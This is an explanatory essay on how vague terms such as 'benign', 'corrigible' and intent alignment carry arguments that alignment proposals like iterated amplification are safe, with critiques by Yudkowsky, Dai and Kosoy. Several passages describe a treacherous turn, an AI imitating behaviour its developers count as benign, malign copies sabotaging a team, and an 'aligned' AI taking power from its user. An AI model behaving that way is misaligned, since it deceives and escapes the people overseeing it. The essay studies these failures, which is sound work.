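# Informal concepts in arguments that AI alignment proposals are safe

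## What "benign" and "trying to help" mean in safety arguments

An alignment proposal is a method for building or training an AI system, together with an argument that the result would be safe. The methods are often technical, but the arguments are mostly in ordinary English. Many depend on terms such as "benign", "corrigible" or "trying to do what we want", which nobody has defined precisely enough for a proof. This raises the question of whether anyone should trust such arguments.

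Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. Here is a stripped-down safety argument:

1. This training method produces an AI that is trying to help its user.
2. An AI that is trying to help its user will not seize power from that user.
3. So this training method produces an AI that will not seize power from its user.

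The argument is valid only if "trying to help" means the same thing in both premises. If the phrase means "gives helpful answers whenever somebody checks", engineers could establish premise 1 by experiment, but premise 2 would be false, because an AI waiting for a chance to act against the user would also pass those checks. If it means "would never act against the user in any situation", premise 2 becomes true almost by definition, but no experiment comes close to establishing premise 1. A reader who switches between the two meanings will find each premise plausible and accept the conclusion, even though the argument doesn't support it under either meaning.

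"Trying to help" is an informal concept. People agree to some extent on when it applies, but it has no definition precise enough for proof. Formalization means replacing such a concept with a mathematical definition. Computer scientists formalized "fast algorithm" by defining it as one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, which let them prove theorems about speed. But their definition also counts as fast an algorithm that takes n^100 steps on an input of size n, which would take longer than a human lifetime for almost any input. Formalization therefore makes proof possible but raises the concern that the definition may no longer match what people meant.

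*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that testing systems can replace defining these terms. Research on general intelligence concerns what a system can do, which researchers can largely assess by measuring performance. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, and good behavior in isolated settings is weak evidence about that. Alignment research therefore depends more on clear concepts, though researchers disagree about whether careful informal analysis can ever be enough.

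### Intent alignment

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition was influential, and researchers now call this property intent alignment.

Christiano explained "aligned" by analogy with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano would still call this assistant aligned, because the word describes motives and not knowledge or ability. Teaching the assistant more about the employer would make the assistant better without making them more aligned.

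In one of Christiano's examples, an AI goes to the store to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user actually prefers oranges. Whether the AI is "trying to do what the user wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. Under the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, "what the user wants" means the particular thing the user wants, which is oranges, and the AI is not trying to get oranges. Under the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, the AI's goal is to do what the user wants, whatever that turns out to be. The AI has this goal but is wrong about what the user wants. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so the AI counts as aligned. An aligned AI in this sense also tries to find out what the user wants, and it decides whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be.

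Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". He expected a sharper concept to lie behind it, one that tracks a real division in the world, but warned that it might not become clear whether he was right until the field had made significant progress. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), a paper in *Mind & Language*, casts doubt on that expectation by questioning the assumption that alignment is a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone names it, as gold does. It also questions whether alignment is binary and whether anyone can clearly operationalize it. If alignment is not a natural kind, there may be no sharper concept to discover, and a formal definition will be partly a matter of choice.

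Other people define "alignment" differently. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, an essay about existential risk from AI, compares Christiano's definition with two others. Jan Leike and colleagues ask how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The apple-buyer fails that test despite meaning well, because the test concerns behavior. Amanda Askell and colleagues measure how far two agents agree in their ranking of outcomes. An AI that likes oranges for its own reasons would do well on that measure, at least on choices of fruit, even if it cared nothing for the user. Christiano has also used the term in another sense. His *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research directions for funding, used "AI alignment" for building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which excludes a well-meaning AI that blunders.

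The spread has not narrowed since. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three ideals:

| Ideal | What researchers try to align | What they align it to |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behavior that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Deployed AI in realistic settings | Some external normative standard |
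| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable AI optimizes for | Targets that do not involve taking over |

The paper also makes the stronger claim that researchers cannot always pursue these ideals together. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning either. In an online exchange with Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai warned that serious policy errors could follow if someone announces an approach that can achieve alignment and readers take the word in a broader sense.

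### Benign, malign and corrigible

In 2017 Christiano was building arguments around a different pair of words, "malign" and "benign". He used "malign" to mean actively optimizing for something bad. A benign system does not do that, but it could still blow up the world through incompetence. Christiano's example of a benign object was a window, which does not optimize for anything bad, though someone could still see a sight through it that drives them crazy.

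In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano described a benign agent as one that "optimizes in accordance with our preferences", which is a stricter definition than "not malign". The window meets only the weaker definition, because it optimizes nothing. The same is true of a chess program, which pursues checkmate, a goal that is hardly bad, without taking anyone's preferences into account.

Whether a goal counts as "something bad" depends partly on how powerful the system pursuing it is. A machine that aims to make paper clips is harmless in a small workshop, but a system with the same aim and the ability to take over whole industries would cause a catastrophe. A method that makes an AI more capable could therefore turn a benign system into a malign one without changing its goal.

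In *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls "benign" a slippery concept. In another 2017 discussion, he said he hoped to know whether it makes sense as an abstraction once his research was further along.

The essay is mainly about the word "corrigible", which describes an AI that is willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. Discussions of corrigibility have often concerned narrow behaviors such as respecting an off-switch. Christiano used the word much more broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about its behavior, clarify their own preferences and keep effective control of their resources. He put the odds at "maybe 50–50" that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is important in analyzing AI systems.

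Christiano's intuition was that a corrigible AI is also aligned, but that an aligned AI need not be corrigible. An AI that works effectively for its user's long-term values might well take power away from the user in the short term, to expand faster or to keep the user safe. Christiano would call that AI aligned but not corrigible. Most users would presumably say it was doing something they did not want, which suggests that "what the user wants" can mean more than one thing.

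### Where the imprecision comes from

The word "trying" is hard to apply to machines because people judge one another's motives from long acquaintance with human minds, and they have no such acquaintance with machines. Christiano thought it was a mistake to assume that a system trained to maximize a score must be trying to maximize that score. He pointed to humans as a counterexample. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not try to maximize it, and many use contraception. For very simple systems, the word does not apply at all. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mentioned digit recognition as an example. A program that reads handwritten digits is useful, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is trying to help.

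Even where "trying" clearly applies, it covers different motives, and the difference matters to a safety argument. One AI might do what its user wants because it shares the user's values. Another might do the same work for wages, which it spends on paper clips. Both are trying to do what the user wants today, but the hired AI has a reason to continue only as long as the arrangement serves its own goals.

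Christiano considered "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". The de dicto reading deals with an AI that doesn't know what its user wants, but it is much less help when the user has no settled wishes. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of behavioral research to point out that people often turn to AI systems before their goals are fully formed. An assistant that treats the prompt as a complete statement of intent can then seem useful without meeting the user's needs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) goes further, concluding that alignment is not well defined because it presumes a sufficiently stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values.

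*Intent alignment seems incoherent* makes the same objection with examples. An instruction to optimize a processor doesn't specify how far to go or what trade-offs to accept. The AI can ask, but the answer comes back in the same ambiguous language, so at some point it has to use its own judgment. Developers also disagree among themselves, and a disgruntled programmer might hijack the official channel for instructions. If the AI then obeys the channel, it is no longer following the developers' intent. To ignore the channel, it must work out their intent in some other way, which the developers would find harder to inspect. The essay concludes that an AI will sooner or later depart from what its developers want unless it can handle all such cases, which would require implementing something like "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

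Seth Herd, whose work the essay discusses, replied that by intent alignment he means only following one person's instructions, in the short term, as that person intended them. He agreed that people have few long-term intentions for an AI to follow. This narrower notion is clearer, but it doesn't solve the problem of the hijacked channel, which can also occur in the short term.

The phrase "what the person wants" is still meaningful, since human assistants routinely work for employers who have not made up their minds. But a safety argument cannot assume that the phrase refers to a fixed preference that the AI learns more and more accurately. In some cases the person has not yet formed a preference, and in others the AI's own questions and suggestions will help form it.

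Dai and Christiano argued over how much error the definition allows, using the example of "mindcrime", in which an AI simulates minds in such detail that they can suffer. Suppose an AI does this because it has failed to infer that its user would be appalled. Christiano counted that as a moral error by an aligned AI. By contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is unaligned, because it knows people do not want this and hides the plot for that reason. Dai did not find Christiano's reading of "trying" intuitive and was unsure where it drew the line. Some failures to infer a person's wishes must be so severe that nobody would still describe the AI as trying to fulfill them, but Christiano's definition does not specify how severe.

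Dai proposed calling an AI X% aligned if, given infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the maximum value physically feasible. Christiano objected that nobody will run an AI with infinite computing power. Such an AI would not make the errors that come from an imperfect model of people, and those errors matter a great deal in practice. He had no formal alternative, and he acknowledged that there may be no binary distinction between success and failure.

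How much error is tolerable also depends on what the AI is meant to follow. Herd argues in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* that language models' approximate understanding of what people want looks good enough for following a person's intent, but not for an autonomous AI that acts directly on human values.

Christiano accepted that an AI could kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want, and he thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this. Any argument that establishes intent alignment therefore still needs a premise about competence to establish safety.

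### Why researchers adopted the words anyway

Shah defended the vague definition by comparing two ways to divide the work. Under what he called the definition-optimization split, researchers first define the behavior they want and then work out how to get it. Under the motivation-competence split, which he saw in Christiano's definition, they first build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

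The definition-optimization split can draw on existing mathematics in expected utility theory, where an agent assigns a number to each outcome and picks the action with the highest average. Shah objected that this framework is brittle, because hard optimization can lead to very bad outcomes if the definition is even slightly wrong. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Shah also noted that researchers had worked in this framework for a long time and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

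Shah expected failures under the motivation-competence split to be milder, because a well-meaning but incompetent system would probably cause small problems. He could also point to people as examples of the motivation half being solved, since he could easily imagine a human sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the optimal behavior for his goals. He admitted that the approach was informal and that researchers had done little work on it. Many researchers would also expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like an expected utility maximizer anyway, an argument Shah did not find compelling.

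Dai liked the split but was wary of what it put in the competence half, which includes helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. A well-motivated AI could give people power faster than their moral judgment could adapt, or produce a philosophical argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Christiano replied that these are different problems that deserve separate discussion, and conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest they were less urgent. Dai's examples count against Shah's expectation that incompetence leads to small problems, at least for powerful systems. The split is still a useful way to organize research, as long as researchers don't assume that the competence half is easier.

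Christiano thought sharper definitions would be useful but were less urgent than progress on the problem itself, which would make the terms easier to define. *AI alignment topics* calls for invariants, properties that persist as someone builds an AI system out of simpler parts. Christiano preferred weaker properties like "not evil" to ones like "aligned with human interests", because a builder might be able to show that no part of a system is working against people without first settling what people want.

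## How one safety argument depends on the word "benign"

Christiano's alignment proposal, iterated amplification, uses each AI to help build the next, so he wanted a property that lasts through construction. His argument that the last AI would be safe uses the word "benign" at every step.

### How iterated amplification works

Developers often train an AI by having people demonstrate a task or score the AI's attempts at it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that this fails when the task is too complicated for a person to evaluate. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or reject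 it and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do.

Iterated amplification repeats two steps. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of the current AI. Asked whether a city should build a bridge, the person might have one copy forecast traffic, another estimate costs and a third look for objections, and then combine the answers. The team is slow and expensive, but it should do better than a single assistant. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the team's answer directly. Copies of this faster model become the assistants in the next round. If the person consults ten assistants each time, the model from the third round approximates an answer built in three layers from a thousand of the original assistant's answers.

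ALBA, an earlier version of the proposal, has the same structure. The amplified team oversees the next AI, which learns by trying to earn high scores from the team.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, improved in a similar way. It searched through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone, and its developers trained the network to predict what the search would find. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longtime critic of Christiano's approach, noted that the rules of Go determine who won, which gave AlphaGo an outside standard to correct its training, while iterated amplification has only the team's judgment.

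### The safety argument as an induction

Call the first AI A₀, and write Amplify(A) for a person working with many copies of A. Each new AI, Aₙ₊₁, is the result of distilling Amplify(Aₙ). The safety argument then goes:

1. A₀ is benign.
2. If Aₙ is benign, Amplify(Aₙ) is benign.
3. If Amplify(Aₙ) is benign, the model distilled from it, Aₙ₊₁, is benign.
4. So every AI in the chain is benign, however capable it becomes.

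Mathematicians use this form of argument, called induction, to prove that something holds for every whole number. The form is valid, so any fault must be in the premises or in a word whose meaning changes from one premise to another.

Christiano believed premises 2 and 3 because, as he told Yudkowsky, "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens"; it results from specific optimization pressures, meaning that some part of the system pushes hard towards a harmful target. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such pressure, combine them in a way that adds capability but not the pressure, and repeat. In 2017 he thought the chance was perhaps as high as 50% that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art AI agents.

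### Does "benign" keep the same meaning?

As with "trying to help", premise 1 is easiest to believe when "benign" describes behavior in tests, which a system as weak as A₀ may pass merely because it can't do much harm. Premises 2 and 3 require a property that also holds in situations nobody tested. Christiano used the word in this stronger sense, in which a benign policy must be benign on every input. Anthropic drew a similar distinction on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025, writing that evaluators should check both whether a model's outputs appear benign and whether the model produces them for the right reason.

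A 2018 disagreement between Dai and Christiano exposed another ambiguity. Christiano's list of what a corrigible AI does includes helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Dai took this to require an AI that can model its user about as well as a human assistant could. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that helps with these things "to the best of their abilities", with no minimum level of ability. He admitted that his essay had been unclear, that even the new wording was not exactly right, and that the situation was "still pretty muddy".

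The weak point of the induction depends on which reading is used. If "benign" requires a minimum level of understanding, the conclusion is reassuring, but A₀ probably isn't benign, because it starts out much worse than people at understanding its user. If "benign" only requires the AI to do its best, A₀ could well qualify, but so could a powerful AI that commits mindcrime on a vast scale because it never learns that its user objects. Using the lenient meaning for A₀ and the demanding one for the conclusion is equivocation.

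Christiano avoided the equivocation by keeping the lenient meaning of "benign" and adding a separate hope, that the AI's understanding of people would improve as amplification went on. Dai asked how much an AI that starts with so little understanding could safely learn this way, and whether anyone could find out without building it. Christiano thought that experiments on breaking complex tasks into simple pieces would help settle the matter before anyone built a very powerful AI. The argument is consistent under the lenient meaning, but it now depends heavily on the hope about understanding, which the induction does not support.

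### Small changes and the paradox of the heap

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. Applying that rule 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox. It has the same form as the induction about AI, with a true starting point, a step that seems harmless each time, and a false conclusion. The paradox arises because "heap" has no sharp boundary, so no single removal seems to destroy the heap, but many removals clearly do.

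"Benign" is vague too, and no distilled model matches its team exactly. Premise 3 therefore relies on a rule much like the one about sand, that a system only slightly different from a benign one is also benign.

A critic of ALBA described how such a chain could go wrong. Suppose people train the first AI to pursue a goal that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones they thought to check. Each AI passes the goal on to a more capable successor, until one is powerful enough to take over. That AI pushes the world into circumstances nobody had considered and pursues the same goal there, with disastrous results, even though every AI agreed with the one before it. The critic thought one could say that things went wrong at the last AI, at the first, or even with the humans who started the chain.

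Christiano answered that an AI trying its best to do what people want would not give its successor a goal that people could see was against their interests. If it did, it would already be misaligned. He also suggested that critics of a concept like this one ask whether the intuitive version is good enough for the argument to work, and whether it is coherent and could one day be formalized. That is a fair test, but his answer covers only conflicts that people can recognize, and the original goal was dangerous because nobody had thought about the circumstances in which it would fail.

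It is also unclear what should count as a slight difference. Yudkowsky compared two imperfect imitations of Christiano. One behaves exactly like him but is 5 IQ points duller, and Yudkowsky would largely trust it. The other only passes as human when people question it. It is close to the original by their tests, but it could have any harmful property that they cannot detect.

### Can a corrigible AI correct itself?

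In *Corrigibility*, Christiano replaced the rule that small changes are harmless with a claim that the system repairs them. An ordinary agent with a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's values will build successors that share the distortion, but a corrigible agent wants its successors to have the overseer's actual values. Even if it knows those values only approximately, it can tell that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compared a chain of such agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides guide them back, rather than along a balance beam. He called the range of agents that correct themselves this way a "broad basin of attraction". He added that his earlier arguments about keeping AIs benign should have been about keeping them corrigible.

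A toy calculation shows why correction would matter. Suppose each round of training adds one unit of error. Without correction, 100 rounds produce 100 units. If each AI also removes half of the error it inherited, the total goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and never reaches 2. In general, if each round adds an error e and leaves a fraction c of the old error in place, the total approaches e/(1 − c), provided c is less than 1. The total must also stay within the basin, where errors are small enough that the AI still wants to be corrected. Christiano's argument therefore depends on steady correction, small new errors and a wide basin, but nobody knows how to measure any of these for a real AI.

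One reader compared the basin to a space probe that people can reprogram only by radio. Its operators can fix almost any mistake in its software, unless they upload a program that permanently stops the probe from receiving instructions.

Yudkowsky expected c in the toy calculation to be greater than 1, so that errors would grow rather than be corrected as the AI became smarter. He thought deference was unnatural for a mind, and compared training for it to training an AI to believe that 51 is a prime number. Since 51 is 3 times 17, the belief conflicts with other things a capable reasoner would work out. An AI might be able to keep the belief permanently, but the more it reflected, the more of its own reasoning it would have to keep separate from the belief.

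Christiano thought corrigible behavior was easier to learn than that. An AI can predict that people who press the off button want it to turn off, or that they don't want it to lie to them, without an accurate model of human values. He also argued that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a strategically deceptive plan. These arguments give good reason to expect a capable AI to know when it is being incorrigible, but Yudkowsky's objection is about whether it would still care.

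Other critics questioned whether the basin exists. One suspected that there is a broad basin of AIs that seem corrigible until they are strong enough to turn on people, but no such basin of AIs that really are corrigible. Another told a story about an AI that decides to help its supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt one of the AI's friends. The AI sees no harm in this exception, because it will probably never come up, and so has no reason to report it as a mistake. The critic admitted that the story was made up and anthropomorphic, but said the original argument for the basin seemed to come from the same kind of story.

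The researcher Max Harms also believes corrigibility has a basin of attraction, but for a different reason. Harms does not expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, but thinks that if developers train an AI to be corrigible and nearly succeed, it should help them modify it further, or at least not resist. People do much of the correcting in this account, so they have to notice what is wrong. Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, a strategy that Robert Wiblin's interview summary describes as high-risk.

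### How small risks accumulate

Suppose "benign" did have a sharp boundary, and that each round kept the AI benign with probability 0.99, independently of the other rounds. The chance of the AI staying benign through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the conclusion would probably be false even though each premise was "almost certainly true". With a probability of 0.999 per round, the chance would be about 0.90. To be 99% confident that the hundredth AI was benign, developers could tolerate a failure probability of only about 1 in 10,000 per round.

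These figures assume that the rounds fail independently. If one hidden flaw determined whether all the rounds failed, the chance of getting through all of them could be as high as 0.99. The risk in each round might also shrink, for instance because more capable AIs are better at checking their successors. If it started at 1% and halved each round, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the chain became.

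Errors accumulate within a round as well. If a team's answer combines ten decisions and any bad decision ruins it, a 1% failure rate per decision gives the team a failure rate of almost 10%. In 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy that he called reliability amplification. Three copies of an agent discuss what to do, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being malign, the chance that at least two are malign is only about 0.03%.

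The more common problem is that exactly one copy is malign, which has a chance of about 3%. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the malign one a third of the time, which brings the overall failure rate back to about 1%. The method only helps if the two good copies can recognize each other or spot the bad proposal. In an example Christiano gave, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers cannot agree, so the failure rate never falls below 1%. The method also fails if the malign copy is much smarter than the others, because it can influence the discussion in ways they don't notice.

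Discussion also takes time away from the task, so the method makes a team more reliable but less capable. Amplification does the opposite. Christiano's condition for progress was that amplification should add more capability for each unit of reliability lost than reliability amplification removes to restore that unit. For example, amplification might add ten units of capability and make failure ten times as likely, while reliability amplification removes four units and makes failure a tenth as likely. Together they would add six units without changing the chance of failure. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some method would meet the condition, but "definitely not a sure thing".

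Voting cannot fix failures that all the copies share. If each of the three copies fails on a question 90% of the time, voting raises the failure rate to 97%, because that is how often at least two of them will fail. Christiano worried that a clever argument might persuade any copy to sabotage the team, in which case showing it to ten copies would turn all ten into saboteurs. He proposed splitting each question until the pieces are too simple to contain such an argument. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions would not include an attack on a careful person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

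Splitting questions this finely makes the team less capable. If no member sees a whole French sentence, the team translates badly, and after enough rounds it may know no French at all and have to look up words in a dictionary. The team could lose some of its understanding of people in the same way, which would make Dai's worry about competence more serious.

### Can benign parts make a malign whole?

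Premise 2 is that a team with benign members is benign. Yudkowsky objected that this isn't true in general, and used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to explain why. In the thought experiment, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and produces replies that make sense to a Chinese speaker. Yudkowsky holds that the room as a whole can understand things that the person inside does not, so the person's character has no influence on what the room does. For example, if the room orders from a restaurant, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order. Similarly, kind and honest people could carry out the steps of a harmful computer program without realizing what it was for.

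This is a realistic worry for iterated amplification, because Christiano described teams whose members each work for a single day and never see the whole problem. Yudkowsky asked how agents able to learn algebra in a day could collectively invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He suspected they would have to run some larger program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not carry over to the result.

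Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization. In his example, a team asks one assistant what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks another assistant which behavior would be best according to those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they create a system that optimizes for a fixed description of the user, whether or not the user would like to correct it. Christiano wrote that good sense is not enough to avoid this, because the person in charge has to understand which kinds of optimization make a system incorrigible.

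So premise 2 needs the extra condition that combining the team's members adds no harmful optimization. With that condition, the premise comes close to saying that the team is benign if nothing makes it malign. The condition still gives researchers something definite to look for, but they would need a theory of harmful optimization to know when they had ruled it out. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* argues that analyzing amplification formally would require a model of humans as agents with limited computing power, and that no existing model is adequate. In *Prize for probable problems*, a request for evidence that the approach would fail, Christiano listed the possibility that some important parts of thinking are too big to learn safely from a person and cannot be safely broken up either.

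### Does training for a property produce it?

Yudkowsky's other main objection was to premise 3. In his view, Christiano repeatedly reasoned "We train for X and get X", when training produces something that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles". Image classifiers, for example, can fail on pictures that look ordinary to people. He thought this problem would be worse in a powerful AI, because its search for effective plans would lead it into unusual situations where it no longer behaved as trained.

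Training also tends to check that a program does what developers want without checking that it does nothing else. For example, developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but would find it much harder to make sure that it isn't also using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals.

Christiano replied that he wanted a model that never fails catastrophically, not an exact match. He called a failure catastrophic if people could not recover from it even in the laboratory. Such a model can leave a wide margin around anything irreversible and make ordinary mistakes elsewhere. Developers would also keep training it on the strange inputs that the system itself generates. Another participant doubted that avoiding catastrophe can be separated from the rest of the job. If people use an AI to help prevent nuclear war, many small decisions could all be slightly wrong in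 the same direction, even though no single one would look like a catastrophe.

To find the remaining failures, Christiano wanted the amplified team to search for inputs on which the newly distilled model would behave malignly. Developers could repeat the search, so a team that was good on average could provide near certainty about the new model even if it missed a flaw in 10% of its searches. A participant pointed out that a team can be good on average across many models and still consistently miss the flaws of the one that matters. Christiano answered that the team would practice repeatedly on the current model, so if it consistently missed that model's flaws, its average performance would be poor.

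The participant then asked about the word "most". A model that is benign at most training steps could still be malign at a few. Christiano suggested freezing a version that seems fine and testing it for much longer. This reduces the problem of accumulation, because developers can discard a bad version before using it to build the next one. But the team still has to recognize malign behavior, so the test, rather than the argument, now depends on the undefined word. That is an improvement if people and AIs agree on the clear cases and every dangerous failure is a clear case.

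Christiano said that if the amplified team cannot certify that a model is benign, "we are just screwed anyway". In his broader disagreement with Yudkowsky, he saw himself as arguing that alignment methods, once they work, have more than a one-in-three chance of continuing to work as AI becomes more capable. He understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would not.

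## Whether informal reasoning can hold against a capable optimizer

People use informal reasoning for most serious decisions, and it usually works, partly because nothing is searching for its gaps. But accountants study tax laws for readings that the drafters never intended, and a gap that seemed too minor to matter can soon cost a government a lot of money. An argument that a powerful AI is safe may have the same problem, because the AI may search for its gaps. The worst case is what researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while people can still correct it and acts against them once they can't. Such an AI would have a reason to find out what its developers count as "benign" behavior and to imitate it.

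### Does safety require a proof?

In 2017 the researcher Jessica Taylor wrote an essay comparing Christiano's approach with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and commenters argued about rigor. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, held that nobody could claim to have solved alignment without a theory that defines "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), defines "aligned AGI" and proves that some specific algorithm meets the definition. Kosoy would accept a well-defined conjecture with a lot of evidence in place of the proof, but would settle for less only under "conditions of extreme despair".

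Kosoy's reason was that people cannot foresee what a much smarter system will do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. People would therefore need to know in general that the AI will not attempt anything harmful, and Kosoy doubted that such knowledge could come from anywhere except mathematics. Kosoy did allow for one case that needs no theory of intelligence. If an AI runs entirely in encrypted form and the key is far away, it is reasonable to call the AI safe while it stays encrypted. But such an AI probably couldn't protect people from other, malicious AIs, which was the job Kosoy had in mind.

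Another participant argued that because nobody knew what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was, researchers couldn't tell whether they were succeeding until a treacherous turn showed they had failed. Taylor disagreed, saying that researchers would notice if they never made the idea more precise or couldn't solve the problem even in toy environments.

Christiano thought that people worry about AI for particular reasons, and that a system would not need a proof if none of those reasons applied to it. He agreed that the prospect of a treacherous turn makes some informal analysis unreliable, but called it "completely wrong" to conclude that it makes all informal analysis unreliable. He suggested that an adequate analysis would track what the system is optimizing and rule out the possibility that something had competently optimized the evidence to mislead people.

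Suppose developers ask an AI whether it intends any harm, and it says no. If they trained it by rewarding reassuring answers, they learn almost nothing from its answer, because it would have said no whether or not that was true. A measurement that training never rewarded, and that the AI does not know about, is better evidence. Developers can compare the two kinds of evidence without defining "harm" or "benign", as long as they know what the training rewarded and what the AI can influence. This is an advantage of Christiano's standard over a general impression that the AI is nice.

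Kosoy asked for an example of a system that would be safe without a mathematical theory. Christiano described one that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates intelligent human behavior. He said it might raise no specific alarm, depending on whom it imitated, but admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system, let alone a competitive one. Kosoy replied that it would have merely human abilities, and that a learned imitation might differ subtly from the original in a way that distorted the person's values. Kosoy also argued that any AI by definition optimizes for some goal, so someone has to show that the goal is a human one.

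Christiano's standard therefore replaces the undefined word "benign" with "optimizing", which is also undefined. That is progress if people can recognize optimization more reliably than good intentions. But optimization can be hard to recognize. In amplification, a team of well-meaning assistants can carry out harmful optimization that none of them notices.

Kosoy's standard is also hard to meet because proving even simple facts about an arbitrary program can be extremely difficult, though programmers can often prove that software is secure if they write it with proof in mind. One later commentator on alignment gave the Collatz conjecture as an example. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have been unable to prove this for decades, although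 the procedure is simple. The commentator thought that methods for generating benign algorithms probably exist, but doubted that anyone could prove that the 175 billion numbers that make up a trained language model are safe. On this view, Kosoy's standard mostly applies to AI that people build in some new way.

A proof covers a real machine only if its assumptions hold for that machine. Kosoy accepts this, and in a more recent discussion of a formal approach called computational superimitation, wanted researchers to reduce the assumptions to a simple and intuitive core, tie them to fields such as physics and evolutionary biology, and test scaled-down models before building a superintelligence this way. Kosoy would go ahead without stronger validation if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. People would have to judge informally whether the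 assumptions were intuitive enough and the tests convincing enough.

### Goodhart's law

Kosoy's argument concerns an AI that can outsmart people. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any deception. It begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced heavy lumps of steel. The story illustrates Goodhart's law. Number and weight were both reasonable proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for useful nails until the factory started to optimize for them.

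Neth gives a numerical example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose the value of a situation is x + y, where x is the amount of happiness and y is the amount of beauty. Limited resources allow only combinations in which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximizes x alone, starting from x = 3 and y = 3, where the total value is 6. Some resources are still unused, so x can rise to about 3.58 without reducing y. The total rises to about 6.58, and anyone who checked the results at this stage would conclude that the proxy was working. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and the process ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where the total is only about 4.25.

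Neth builds on a 2020 theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They proved that if a proxy leaves out some features of the world, and all the features compete for the same resources, then maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature down to its lowest possible value. Maximizing the proxy can still increase total value. In one of Neth's examples, somebody who starts from x = 2 and y = 2, with a total value of 4, ends at 4.25. In another, value is x + 2y and the resources allow any combination in which x + y is at most 5. Maximizing a proxy that includes only y then gives the highest possible value.

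An imperfect definition can hold under any amount of optimization if the outcome that maximizes it also maximizes what people care about. But checking this requires knowing the true value function, and people use proxies because they can't write that function down.

Wentworth applied Goodhart's law to a deliberately crude alignment proposal, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the ones labeled good. Wherever the labelers make mistakes, the AI learns to produce things that look good to them. With enough optimization pressure, it might create a world that looks wonderful but is only a facade, perhaps with no living people. Even if the labels were perfect, the AI might learn a goal that matches them only in situations like those in training. In both cases, the results look fine at first.

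### Correlation and mutual information

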